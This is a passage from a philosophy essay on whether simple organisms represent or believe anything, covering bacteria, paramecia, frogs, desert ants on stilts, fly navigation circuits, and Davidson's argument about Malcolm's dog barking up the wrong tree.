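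Some magnetotactic bacteria also sense oxygen and turn back if it increases, so the magnetic field gives them only a line to swim along. But they still rely on a fixed pair of signs, so they would not meet Dretske's stricter condition.

*E. coli* makes similar apparent mistakes. In the 1960s, Julius Adler found that it swims towards some chemicals it can't use, such as D-fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose. The bacterium is wrong about fucose if its states represent food, but right if they represent molecules that fit a certain receptor.

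### Fodor's paramecia

A paramecium is a single-celled pond organism, much larger than a bacterium, that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs. When it bumps into something, channels at its front end open and let in calcium. The hairs beat backwards for a moment, and the paramecium retreats, turns and sets off again.

Jerry Fodor thought that human behaviour depends on mental representations, and critics asked what stopped him from attributing them to paramecia too. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, explains the worry that without a principled way to separate systems that represent from those that don't, there would be no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips. Paper clips also respond to things, for example by bending when someone pulls them.

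Fodor's answer, in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), relies on distinguishing *nomic* from *nonnomic* properties. A nomic property, such as brightness or pressure, appears in laws of nature. His example of a nonnomic property is being a crumpled shirt. There are laws about how cotton reflects light, but none about crumpled shirts as such, which can be any colour or material and lie in any position. A person can still pick the crumpled shirts out of a pile of laundry.

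One can set out the argument like this:

1. If a law connects a property of the stimulus to the organism's response, the law explains the response and there is no need for a representation.
2. People respond selectively to some properties that no law connects to their responses.
3. They can do this because they detect nomic properties, such as patterns of light, and infer from them that a crumpled shirt is there. They then act on a state that represents it as a crumpled shirt.
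4. Paramecia respond only to nomic properties, so there is no reason to think that they have mental representations.

The third step depends on Fodor and Pylyshyn's (1981) view that perceiving involves inference and that inference consists of transforming mental representations.

Fodor's test excludes paper clips, thermostats and the bacteria described above. It may also exclude frogs, since a frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, which seem to be nomic properties. Silvers thinks counterexamples make the argument inconclusive even for the cases Fodor had in mind.

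The test also appears to be circular. Fodor himself holds that a shirt affects a person only through nomic properties, such as the brightness of its folds. So in principle, we could explain each of the person's choices by listing the patterns of light that led to it, without mentioning crumpled shirts. Fodor would presumably reply that the person is responding to crumpled shirts, not to a very long list of patterns. But if that is true, the obvious reason is that the person represents them as crumpled shirts. We would then have to know whether an organism has representations before we could use the test to find out.

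Fodor could point to our ability to recognise new cases. Someone who has only ever seen cotton shirts will recognise a crumpled paper one, which a list of familiar patterns wouldn't predict. This is good evidence of a flexibility that paramecia lack, but an experimenter could test for that flexibility without deciding which properties figure in laws.

### Burge's line at perceptual constancy

Tyler Burge also denies that bacteria and paramecia represent anything, but for a different reason, which he gives in *Origins of Perception* (2010), a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese. Burge distinguishes perception from *information registration*, his name for tracking. The tracked thing may also cause the state, and the correlation may have a biological function, but neither is required. Plants register light, paramecia register chemicals and water pumps register the level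 of a liquid.

Burge doesn't mind if biologists call this representation, but he thinks the word adds nothing to their explanations. The correlations, causes and functions already explain what the organism does, without anyone calling its state accurate or inaccurate. Someone could also call a planet's position an inaccurate representation of its usual orbit, but astronomers wouldn't learn anything from that.

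He thinks that vision science is different because it has to explain how animals get things right and wrong. Different objects, such as Dupre's small cup nearby and large cup further away, can cast the same image on the retina, so the image alone doesn't determine what is there. The visual system usually reaches the right answer anyway, and illusions happen when it reaches the wrong one.

Perceptual constancy is the ability to represent something as the same despite large changes in the stimulation it causes. For example, a square table still looks square as you walk around it. Burge proposes that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has such constancies. Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, credits this proposal with helping to make constancies a major topic in the philosophy of mind. According to a review of *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical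 Reviews*, Burge is certain that constancies are sufficient for perception but only conjectures that they are necessary.

He also rejects Dretske's idea that misrepresenting is a failure of function. Suppose an animal's predator alarm goes off too often, and the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms are inaccurate, but they benefit the animal. Burge concludes that accuracy and biological success are different standards, even though they often coincide.

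A defender of selected functions can reasonably reply that the alarm's function depends on why the alarm exists. It may exist because it helped ancestors when a predator was present. A false alarm would then count as a failure, even if it did the animal some good.

#### Bacteria below the line

Many organisms navigate by comparing how strongly something stimulates different parts of their body and turning accordingly. Burge mentions that moths do this with light, and that salmon cross thousands of miles of ocean by following a series of smells. He doesn't count either ability as perception, because it depends only on how strong the stimulation is and where it falls on the body. Salmon retain information about earlier smells, but Burge doesn't think this is enough for representation. He would presumably say the same about *E. coli*'s methyl groups.

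The magnetotactic bacterium is clearly below his line. The earth's magnetic field and a bar magnet turn it in the same way, and nothing in the cell distinguishes their effects.

*E. coli* is a harder case because it tumbles equally often in weak and strong broth, which looks a bit like constancy. But the concentration around a cell can rise either because the cell swims towards a source or because someone adds more of the chemical, and a cell with constancy for the location of food would respond differently to the two. When Macnab and Koshland added more of the chemical, their cells swam smoothly even though no source lay ahead. *E. coli*'s methylation likewise adjusts to the stimulation whatever its cause.

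#### Toads above the line

Toads hunting prey respond to its real size. They treat a small nearby object differently from a larger, more distant one, even when both take up the same angle in their visual field. Two weeks after metamorphosis, midwife toads still judge prey mainly by visual angle, although they respond somewhat to the real size of distant objects. About six months later, they take distance into account, and they may not need experience to develop this ability.

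To do this, a toad needs information about distance. Its eyes hardly move in their sockets, so the difference between the images in its two eyes can indicate an object's distance. Frogs also use how high an object appears in the visual field. If the eyes are at height h and the object is on the ground at an angle θ below the horizontal, the distance is h/tan θ.

Experimenters tested this by raising frogs' eyes higher above the ground than usual. The frogs then snapped short of their prey, as if they assumed their eyes were about 3 centimetres up. Suppose the eyes are 5 centimetres up and the prey is 10 centimetres away. The prey appears about 27 degrees below the horizontal, which would put it 6 centimetres away if the eyes were 3 centimetres up. A frog that uses only this cue will snap 4 centimetres short.

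This is a much better example of error than a frog striking at a pellet. The frog's tongue goes to the wrong place because some state in its brain misrepresents distance, and one can calculate the size of the error. The explanation doesn't depend on whether the frog is after a fly, food or a small dark thing.

An animal can judge distance without having size constancy. Nityananda (2015) tested praying mantises in a miniature 3D cinema, using virtual prey of different sizes at different apparent distances. The mantises struck most often when the prey appeared to be 2.5 centimetres away, so distance affected their behaviour, but they didn't favour prey of a particular real size. Burge can accept this, since he prefers to ask which *aspects* of a sensory system are perceptual. By his standard, a newly developed midwife toad might perceive where its prey is before it perceives how big the prey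 is.

### Is the line too high?

Applying his standard to people, Burge thinks that tasting salt probably isn't perception, because the sensation correlates quite directly with salt on the tongue. He thinks that feeling where on the tongue the taste is may be perception. But if your porridge tastes salty when there is no salt in it, it's natural to say that your sense of taste has got something wrong. If that counts as misrepresentation, constancy isn't necessary for representation, and the case for denying that bacteria represent is weaker.

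Biologists also may not be able to do without accuracy. In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how precisely a cell could measure the concentration of a chemical when molecules reach it at random. The relative error is roughly 1/√(DacT), where D is how quickly the molecules diffuse, a is the size of the cell, c is the concentration and T is how long the measurement takes. For a cell the size of *E. coli*, a typical small molecule at one micromolar and a one-second measurement, the error is around 0.1 per cent. Burge could reply that this only limits how closely the cell's state can correlate with the concentration. That seems right, but the correlation is with something outside the cell, and it helps to explain how the cell behaves.

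Another problem is that Burge doesn't give a general account of how constancies differ from other steady responses to changing stimulation. He says that constancies are specific to features of the environment, such as shape or distance, whereas simpler systems rely on all-purpose weighting and averaging. Beyond that, he leaves the distinction to science.

Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, argue that the difference is too small to matter. A constancy mechanism automatically turns varied stimulation into a response that correlates with something in the environment. They argue that if a mere sensory response isn't a representation, the output of a constancy mechanism isn't one either. They conclude that constancy isn't enough for representation, and so that Burge sets the threshold too low. But someone who is sure that toads represent distance could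 agree that the difference is small and conclude that bacteria represent things too. That person would also find it easier to take biologists' psychological descriptions of bacteria literally, as Figdor does.

I think the frog's miscalculated strike gives Burge the better of this argument, at least as far as toads and magnetotactic bacteria are concerned.

The frog's strike falls short because its brain works out distance from an angle and an assumed height, and the assumed height was wrong. A magnetic field turns a magnetotactic bacterium directly, without any such calculation. *E. coli* is an intermediate case because its response depends on comparing two quantities, but neither is an estimate of where the food is.

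### How representing could begin

Some system, whichever it was, must have been the first to represent anything. Wu argues that the leading theories of mind can't explain how this happened, because each starts with a system that already represents.

Wu is interested in states that meet three conditions. The state must be about something, and the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about. The state must also be able to be wrong, and the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer.

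Fodor's theory explains how people think with mental symbols, but it takes the symbols for granted. Burge explains how animals come to perceive objects, but he starts with sensory systems that are already connected to the world in the right way. Teleosemantics seems more promising, since natural selection doesn't require any representations. Wu accepts this, but points out that the theory gives content only to states that the organism already uses in the right way. It therefore doesn't explain how organisms came to use states in that way, which is what we wanted to know.

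Saying that the arrangement is innate only moves the problem back to the organism's ancestors. Wu compares this to using genetic replication to explain the first replicator. A successful theory would have to describe the earlier system without assuming that it represents, and then explain how representation arose from it.

Magnetotactic bacteria are a good test of this argument. Nobody knows exactly how they evolved, but it could have gone like this. Their ancestors swam in whatever direction they were facing. Some of them made magnetic crystals for an unrelated reason, such as storing iron, and in a few cells the crystals happened to form a chain. Those cells swam more directly to water low in oxygen and left more descendants. Eventually, bacteria had chains *because* chains had led their ancestors to such water.

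This explanation doesn't assume that the ancestors represented anything. Their flagella pushed them forwards both before and after they had crystals. Yet on Millikan's theory, the resulting state can be wrong about where the safe water is. For this simple kind of representation, teleosemantics seems to do what Wu says it can't.

Wu could reply that the bacterium doesn't meet the third condition. A cell that relies on its compass alone can't detect the mistake when a magnet leads it into oxygen. *E. coli* has feedback, but the feedback returns CheA to its usual activity whether the cell is approaching aspartate or useless fucose, so it doesn't detect that kind of mistake either.

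That reply protects Wu's argument by limiting it to more sophisticated systems. Teleosemantics could still explain how the simplest representations began, if bacteria have any. The reply also sets a standard that a frog may not meet, since a frog can be wrong about a distance without anything in it registering the error.

The evolutionary explanation doesn't identify the first bacterium that represented anything. Selection takes many generations, so there may be no exact point at which the chain acquired its function. But biologists can explain where frogs came from even though there was no definite first frog either.

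## The desert ant's route home

A desert ant can find its way back to its nest from hundreds of metres away, whereas *E. coli* can't use its chemical trace of the last few seconds to return to where it was. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, where it forages alone for insects that have died in the heat. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, a trip can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour. The ant wanders on the way out, but once it has found food it runs almost straight back to a nest entrance that is hard to see. It can't sense the nest for most of that run, so it is a good test of decoupling.

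### Adding up the steps

The ant gets home by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its own movements. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* explains that the ant needs the direction and distance of each stretch of the journey. It gets the direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. The running total gives the ant a home vector, the direction and distance from its present position to the nest.

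If s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps the ant has taken, each with a length and a direction, the home vector h is minus their sum:

h = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose an ant walks 3 metres east from its nest and then 4 metres north. Its position is now (3, 4), measured in metres east and north of the nest. Its home vector is (−3, −4), or 3 metres west and 4 metres south. The run home is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres long, about 37 degrees west of due south.

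The ant doesn't have to remember its route to do this. After the first leg the home vector was (−3, 0), and subtracting the second leg gives (−3, −4). On the way home the same process shrinks the vector, and when it reaches zero the ant should be at the nest. Real ants make small mistakes at each step, which *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* simulates by adding an error term to the sum. An ant that doesn't find the entrance runs in ever larger loops, returning repeatedly to where the nest should have been, and the loops cover more ground after a longer trip.

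Suppose someone carries the ant 10 metres due east before it starts for home. The ant travels in a closed box, so it neither walks nor sees the ground go past. It is now at (13, 4), but its home vector is still (−3, −4), so it will run 5 metres and start searching at (10, 0), 10 metres east of the nest. Wherever the ant found the food, its search will be off by exactly the distance and direction it was carried.

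### Carrying insects off course

Researchers have done this over shorter distances. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, ants of another species visited a feeder 125 centimetres from their nest, and the experimenters moved 24 of them 50 centimetres to the left or right. The ants set off towards where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them. Those moved left ran about 48 centimetres on average, and those moved right about 65, before curving towards the real nest, presumably because they recognised something around them.

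The dung beetle *Scarabaeus galenus* also uses path integration to carry pellets to its burrow, but it doesn't seem to use landmarks to correct its route. In *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks*, experimenters moved 27 beetles by 50 centimetres. For every centimetre of sideways displacement, the centre of the beetles' search shifted by 0.94 centimetres. Perfect path integration with no correction would give a shift of 1 centimetre.

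*Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when an experimenter picks up a *Cataglyphis* ant at a feeder and puts it down beside its own nest entrance. The ant ignores the nest's smell, the small landmarks around the hole and the other ants rushing in and out. It runs away from the nest, in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. Its home vector returns to zero only once it is inside the nest.

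### Stilts and stumps

These experiments show that something in the ant corresponds to a distance, but not how the ant measures it. A researcher suggested in 1904 that ants use their steps, and in 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested this by changing the length of ants' legs.

Experimenters trained desert ants to walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder along a straight metal channel with plain grey walls. At the feeder they caught the ants and glued pig bristles to the legs of some, as stilts. They cut the legs of others halfway along the shin to make stumps. They then gave each ant a piece of food and put the ant in a second channel, parallel to the first, with no nest in it. They noted where the ant stopped running steadily and began to turn back and forth in search of the nest entrance.

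Later the same ants walked out to the feeder on their altered legs, and the experimenters tested them again. Each group had 25 ants. The search distances in the table are medians, and the stride lengths come from films of other ants.

| | Normal legs | Stilts | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stride | 13.0 mm | 14.8 mm | 8.6 mm |
| Search begins, legs altered at the feeder | 10.20 m | 15.30 m | 5.75 m |
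| Search begins, legs altered before setting out | – | 10.55 m | 10.25 m |

Ants on stilts overshot by about 5 metres, and ants on stumps stopped well short. In the second test, ants that walked both ways on stilts, or both ways on stumps, stopped in about the right place, which shows that the surgery hadn't damaged their navigation.

The match with stride length is good but imperfect. If each ant had taken as many strides home as on the way out, the ants on stilts would have walked about 11.6 metres and the ants on stumps about 6.7. The ants on stilts went much further. Wittlinger and his colleagues pointed out that ants take longer strides when they run faster, and that stilts slowed the ants down. Correcting for this raised the predicted distance to 14.25 metres, which isn't significantly different from what they observed. However, the correction assumes a running speed of 0.48 metres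 per second, and the ants on stilts averaged only 0.29.

The experiment rules out that ants simply time their walk. The ants on stilts were slightly slower than normal ants, so they would have stopped at about 9.5 metres if they had run for a fixed time.

*Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* explains that the mechanism nicknamed the "step counter" takes account of the length of strides as well as their number, since a normal ant's strides vary with its speed and load. The mechanism presumably can't allow for a bristle on the end of a leg. *Cataglyphis* also measures distance from the movement of the ground across its eyes, and *Two distance memories in desert ants* reports that the two methods seem to have evolved independently.

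### Being wrong about an absent nest

An ant's home vector was accurate at the feeder, because the ant had measured the 10 metres on its normal legs. The error grew as it walked back on stilts. After 10.2 metres it had used up only two-thirds of the vector, so it ran past the point where the nest should have been and searched carefully around a bare stretch of channel.

Nothing in that stretch of channel looked or smelled like a nest, so we can't explain the ant's behaviour as a response to something there. A frog that strikes at a pellet is at least responding to the pellet, but the ant acted on a quantity left over from an earlier journey. An experimenter can measure how far off that quantity was.

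If the content of the ant's state is that the nest is about 770 strides away, then an ant on stilts that takes 770 strides has made no mistake. The frog's pellet raised the same problem, and selected function again gives a partial answer, because strides helped the ant's ancestors only by bringing them to the nest. A better answer, which wasn't available for the frog, is that the mechanism adjusts for stride length. That would make no sense if its function were to count strides, but it makes good sense if its function is to track distance.

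After returning home, the ant also stores the vector of its last trip in long-term memory, where it can remain for days. It can then reverse this vector to get a food vector that leads back to the feeder.

Voegeli and colleagues tested whether ants could use two such memories together. They trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 metres from the nest at an angle of 45 degrees to A. The feeders were 4.1 metres apart, but no ant had ever walked directly between them. The experimenters then removed A and opened a new channel that ran past its position, with B's position 4.1 metres along on one side. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side, and the ants gradually moved their search towards B. Of 17 ants that knew only A, eight turned first on one side and nine on the other.

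Inside a channel, an ant sees only a strip of sky, which distorts its compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. Voegeli and colleagues calculated where this distortion should lead each ant to wrongly place B. The ants concentrated their searches closer to these wrong positions than to the right one.

Voegeli and colleagues think an ant can take a new shortcut without a mental map, though psychologists have often treated such shortcuts as proof of one. On their account, an ant that has given up on feeder A retrieves the food vector for feeder B and walks until its running total matches that vector. The running total already includes the walk to A, so the ant doesn't need to work out how the two feeders are related.

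### The compass in a fly's brain

All this evidence comes from behaviour, so a critic might wonder whether any physical state in the insect carries the stored quantity. The best evidence that one does comes from fruit flies, whose brains researchers can watch and alter while the flies walk. This evidence concerns direction, and a home vector also needs distance.

*Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (Seelig and Jayaraman, 2015) describes an experiment on flies that walked on a floating ball with their heads held still. A display around the fly turned as the fly turned the ball. The experimenters used a fluorescent protein to record activity in a ring-shaped part of the brain, the ellipsoid body. One section of the ring was active at a time, and this "bump" moved round the ring as the fly turned, tracking the direction it was facing. There was still only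 one bump when the display showed a complicated scene, so the ring wasn't a picture of what the fly saw.

In complete darkness, the bump kept following the fly's turns but gradually drifted from the true heading. If the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes held its position for more than 30 seconds. If it faded from view, it reappeared in the expected place once the fly began to move. This resembles the ant's running total, which also continues without landmarks and gradually becomes less accurate.

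Those findings were correlations, but later experimenters manipulated the neurones. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used laser light to switch on neurones at a chosen place in the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one faded. When the light went off, the new bump stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. The results fit a circuit in which active neurones excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest, so that one bump can sustain itself. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) identified the neurones that push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise as the fly turns, and found that the fly's compass needs them to track heading in the dark.

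This shows that the circuit stores a heading, but not that the fly uses it, because the false bump didn't significantly disturb the flies' behaviour in Kim's experiment. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provided much of the missing evidence. Flies will often walk a long way in one arbitrary direction relative to a bright bar. When the experimenters suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the heading bump also moved by about 90 degrees. But a second bump, in a different group of neurones, stayed where it was, and the fly turned back to its original course. The second bump seemed to track the direction the fly was trying to go.

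The researchers then used light to place the goal bump at one of two positions, which they expected to correspond to roughly opposite directions. The flies turned and walked accordingly, in directions that differed by 166 degrees on average. A third group of neurones receives both signals and steers the fly according to the difference between them. When the researchers blocked the output of some of these neurones, flies were worse at holding a course.

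The two bumps can stand for the same direction but have different functions. One corresponds to where the fly is facing and the other to where it is going to turn. Chalmers's example of two AI systems, one that believes an earthquake has happened and one that wants an earthquake, had the same structure. In the fly, experimenters can tell the two signals apart by seeing what each one does. Gaby Maimon, who led this work, says in Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* that flies have a goal direction "along which they intend to walk". Figdor would take "intend" literally, but the experiments support a weaker claim, that the fly stores a direction that causes it to turn when it isn't facing that way.

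Newer work has extended this to a behaviour that many biologists had explained as a reflex. Flies follow a scent trail by repeatedly leaving it and returning to its edge. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies follow a virtual trail of cider vinegar for ten minutes, then removed it while the flies were outside it. The flies kept walking for hundreds of millimetres in the direction that had previously taken them back. The same goal neurones were involved, but the flies appeared to have stored only a direction, whereas a desert ant also stores distance.

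This evidence comes from flies, but the brain region that contains these circuits is similar across insects. The most direct test in ants would be to change an ant's home vector and see whether it searches where the new vector points.

### A symbol or a control variable?

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel thinks that path integration shows that brains compute with symbols. To add the latest step to a running total, the ant's brain must have stored that total in a form it can retrieve, change and store again, as a computer does with a number in its memory. Learning by association doesn't explain the ant's route, because association strengthens a link through repetition and the ant runs home along a line it has never walked before. In *On being Simple Minded*, Carruthers uses Gallistel's work to make the same point, describing the ant as computing a new value for a variable each time it turns.

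The argument for a stored and updated quantity is strong. It is less clear whether to call that quantity a symbol, since the fly's bump of neural activity moves continuously around a ring, more like a compass needle than a written number.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny sets a stricter condition for comparing an animal's state to a belief. He also uses the word "decoupled", but he means that the state isn't tied to any particular response. Someone who knows that there is a river behind the house can use this knowledge to fetch water, go fishing or decide against buying the house. A state that works only as an instruction to run in a certain direction doesn't meet this condition, even if it works when the nest is absent.

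The home vector does better on Sterelny's test than it first appears to. The ant uses it to run home, to decide when to start searching and, in reverse, to return to the food. According to Voegeli and colleagues, path integration also helps ants learn what the surroundings look like from useful places. But all of these uses serve navigation, and the connection between the vector and the ant's movement is rigid. An ant at its nest entrance keeps following the vector even when everything it can smell and see shows that it is home.

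Sceptics say that the home vector is merely a control variable, a quantity that the ant runs down to zero, and that calling it *about* the nest adds nothing. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes how an insect can steer by comparing the direction it is facing with the direction it needs. A thermostat also acts to reduce a difference. Like the vector, a kitchen timer runs down without any further contact with the egg it is timing, and it rings at the wrong time if the cook set it wrongly, but hardly anyone would say that it represents the egg.

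But the cook chooses the timer's setting, whereas the ant's own movements set the vector, and the ant gets home only if the vector matches the layout of the ground. That is also why the vector passes Ramsey's job description test, as the groove in his driverless car did. A quantity can control behaviour and still be right or wrong about something. To explain why ants on stilts ran 5 metres too far, we need both what the vector made them do and how inaccurate it was. The sceptic's comparison is more convincing as a reason to doubt that the ant *believes* anything.

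### Do ants and bees believe anything?

Carruthers thinks they do. He doesn't require language or consciousness, but he rejects Dennett's lenient standard, on which behaviour that we can interpret as rational is enough. In his view, a creature with a mind has separate belief states and desire states. Perception informs the beliefs, and the beliefs and desires together select an action in a way that depends on their contents. The states must also have parts, and those parts must affect what the states do. Fixed routines don't count, so a tick that lets go of its perch when it detects butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, has no mind on this account.

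The psychologist Anthony Dickinson sets a higher standard, which he thinks rats meet. After a food has made a rat sick and the rat has come across that food again, the rat stops pressing the lever that used to deliver it, even when pressing no longer produces anything. The rat seems to know what the lever causes. Carruthers replies that this is only one kind of practical reasoning. A bird that flies to its hidden food needs to represent where the food is, but it doesn't need to think that flying will cause it to arrive.

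Carruthers's best case among insects is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances on the comb, and the angle and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. So the same state can guide both a flight and a dance. Bees also dance for pollen, water and new nest sites. Carruthers argues that a bee's current goal can combine with any of the locations it has stored, producing a flight it has never made.

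The main objection uses the generality constraint, the requirement that a thinker be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that honeybees don't satisfy it. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, had already argued that the constraint has several versions, and that the well-motivated ones support the view that invertebrates have concepts. The constraint's history supports Carruthers's view a little, since according to *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Gareth Evans applied it to theories of *human* thought, and philosophers only later used it to test other creatures. Requiring every possible combination seems too strict, since it isn't obvious that people can manage that either.

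Ants meet a weak version of this requirement. A *Cataglyphis* ant can store one vector for feeder A and another for feeder B, and it could have learned the reverse if the feeders had been swapped. It can also use a vector in different ways, running one way when it carries food and the opposite way when it sets out to get more. It seems to take a vector's reliability into account, since it searches more widely after a longer trip. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, thinks that almost every animal studied represents how likely things are.

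But Voegeli and colleagues also report evidence against ants having beliefs in any richer sense. An ant that knows both feeders and recognises the landmarks around A has the information it needs to go straight from A to B, even if someone carried it to A from the nest. In preliminary experiments, ants failed to do this. They apparently couldn't combine what they saw with the vectors they had stored.

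In the other experiment, ants walked to a feeder, and the researchers always carried them to another spot nearby before letting them walk home. The sensible solution is to store the outward and homeward directions separately, as people in a town with one-way streets learn to do in a day or two. After dozens of trips, the ants had adjusted their homeward direction somewhat, but their outward direction had shifted by the same amount, because an ant's food vector is always its home vector reversed.

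## The dog barking up the wrong tree

Desert ants can't combine what they see with the vectors they have stored, which counts against saying that they believe anything. Dogs are a more promising case, and people who live with a dog often say confidently what it thinks. In "Thoughtless Brutes", from the early 1970s, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost surely be right.

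The dog seems to believe, falsely, that the cat is in the oak. There is no cat there for it to respond to, and its behaviour makes sense if it wants the cat and thinks the cat is up there. If it had seen the cat swerve, it would presumably have run to the maple. But this is a story, not an experiment, and a dog that had merely learned to bark at whichever tree a cat last ran towards would look the same to an observer.

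### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson replied to Malcolm in "Rational Animals" (1982), arguing that a creature without language has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Davidson began with the oak, which is the oldest tree nearby. He asked whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree, or that it chose the same tree as last time, and he found it hard to make sense of these questions. They make sense for a person, since a neighbour who wrongly thinks the maple is older can believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree. So replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true report of someone's belief false. Philosophers call this opacity, and Davidson took it to be a mark of talk about propositional attitudes. He doubted that we are reporting a belief of the dog's if we can't say which descriptions of the tree would keep the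 report true.

Davidson argued that the problem remains even if we say only that the dog thinks, *of that tree*, that the cat went up it, because the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. No particular one is required, but without a good number of them there would be no reason to say that the dog's belief was about a tree. In *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, Nelson (2024) illustrates the same difficulty with a mouse looking at a table. The mouse doesn't set tables for meals or leave its keys on them, so it is doubtful that it thinks of this thing as a *table*.

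Davidson admitted that these points show only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". His main argument is different:

1. Every propositional attitude requires beliefs. Nobody can hope or fear that the cat is up the oak without believing various things about cats and trees.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief. It must grasp that what it believes could be false.
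3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.
4. So a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

The conclusion depends on the second premise. Malcolm agreed that being aware of one's own awareness requires language, but he thought a dog could believe that the cat went up the oak without reflecting in this way. If he is right, the third premise shows only that dogs have no beliefs about beliefs.

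Davidson defended the second premise by considering surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find none. In his view, your surprise involves both losing that belief and coming to believe that it was false, which is a belief about a belief. He claimed that nobody could have enough beliefs to count as a believer without being open to surprises of this kind.

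Davidson relied on communication to support the third premise. If two people disagree about whether the cat is in the oak, each must take the other to be talking about the same tree, and each must see that they can't both be right. This gives them the idea of a world that is a certain way whatever anyone thinks. He compared this to judging distance. Someone who could never move from one spot would know the direction of many objects but not how far away they were, while someone who can move can take bearings from two places. Two creatures that respond to the same object and share a language provide the two bearings.

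Murphy's *Donald Davidson*, a page of university teaching notes, explains this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other monkey an example of a mistake to respond to. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake, but on Davidson's view it could never realise that it had.

Davidson admitted he didn't know how to show that communication is the *only* way a creature could get the idea of objective truth, but he couldn't think of another.

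### Beliefs that our sentences fit loosely

Few philosophers have found the argument about the oak convincing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021). One reason is that similar problems arise with people. A small child who has never heard that trees need water can still believe that the cat is up the tree.

Experiments could also answer some of Davidson's questions. If the dog thinks of the oak as the tree the cat climbed last time, it should tend to run there even when the cat has headed somewhere else. If it identifies the tree by smell, it should tend to go to a different tree when an experimenter moves the smell there. The dog surely doesn't think of the oak as the oldest tree in sight, because nothing suggests that it can tell how old trees are.

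It might still be impossible to put the dog's belief into words exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that the dog may think of the cat as something to chase or eat, not as a four-legged mammal that meows. "The cat is up the oak" would then describe the dog's belief only roughly, as a caption describes a photograph. But the belief could be definite, just as a photograph shows something definite even though no caption captures the angle of every branch. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp likewise thinks that some animals have thoughts whose parts can be recombined, although these thoughts aren't structured like sentences.

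It was also hard to say exactly what the frog represented, but the frog could still be definitely wrong about the experimenter's hand. The dog's mistake is easier to establish because it is about a place. Whether the dog takes the thing it was chasing to be a cat, an animal or a meal, it is wrong about that thing being in the oak.

Roskies (2015) also points out in *Davidson on Believers* that showing beliefs and sentences are both opaque doesn't show that believers need sentences, because something else might be opaque too. Even if belief did require a language, it might not be a spoken one. Roskies mentions Fodor's view that thinking takes place in an inner language of thought, which an animal could have without being able to talk.

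### Being wrong without the concept of being wrong

People can have measles without having the concept of measles, and a creature may likewise have beliefs without having the concept of belief. The ants on stilts searched for their nest in the wrong place, and experimenters measured their error, though presumably no ant has ever thought that it was mistaken.

Davidson would reply that the ant is mistaken only by our standards. The introduction to Davidson (2004), *Problems of Rationality*, explains that he thought a thinker needs the concept of being mistaken by its own standards. But selected function provides a standard that doesn't depend on our opinion or the animal's. If a dog's ancestors caught prey because they kept track of where it went, the dog's state has failed at its function when the cat is in the other tree. Davidson needs a further reason to deny that this is enough for a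 false belief, and the reason he gives is surprise.

Roskies argues that surprise counts against Davidson. In one experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then put a second toy behind the screen as they watched. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes they don't expect. Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys can be surprised. If surprise requires the concept of belief, as Davidson said, then they have that concept without language, and the third premise is false.

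Davidson distinguished being startled from being surprised, so he could answer that the infants were only startled. They may have noticed that the scene didn't match what they expected without thinking about their expectation. This seems a fair reply to the experiment, since even *E. coli* compares its present surroundings with its recent past. But it creates a problem for the second premise. Creatures without language can be surprised if that just means detecting a mismatch. If surprise instead requires forming a belief about an earlier belief, it is unclear why every believer must be capable of it. When the dog hears the cat yowl in the maple and runs over there, it has replaced one view of where the cat is with another. It may not think about having done so, and Davidson doesn't explain why it would have to.

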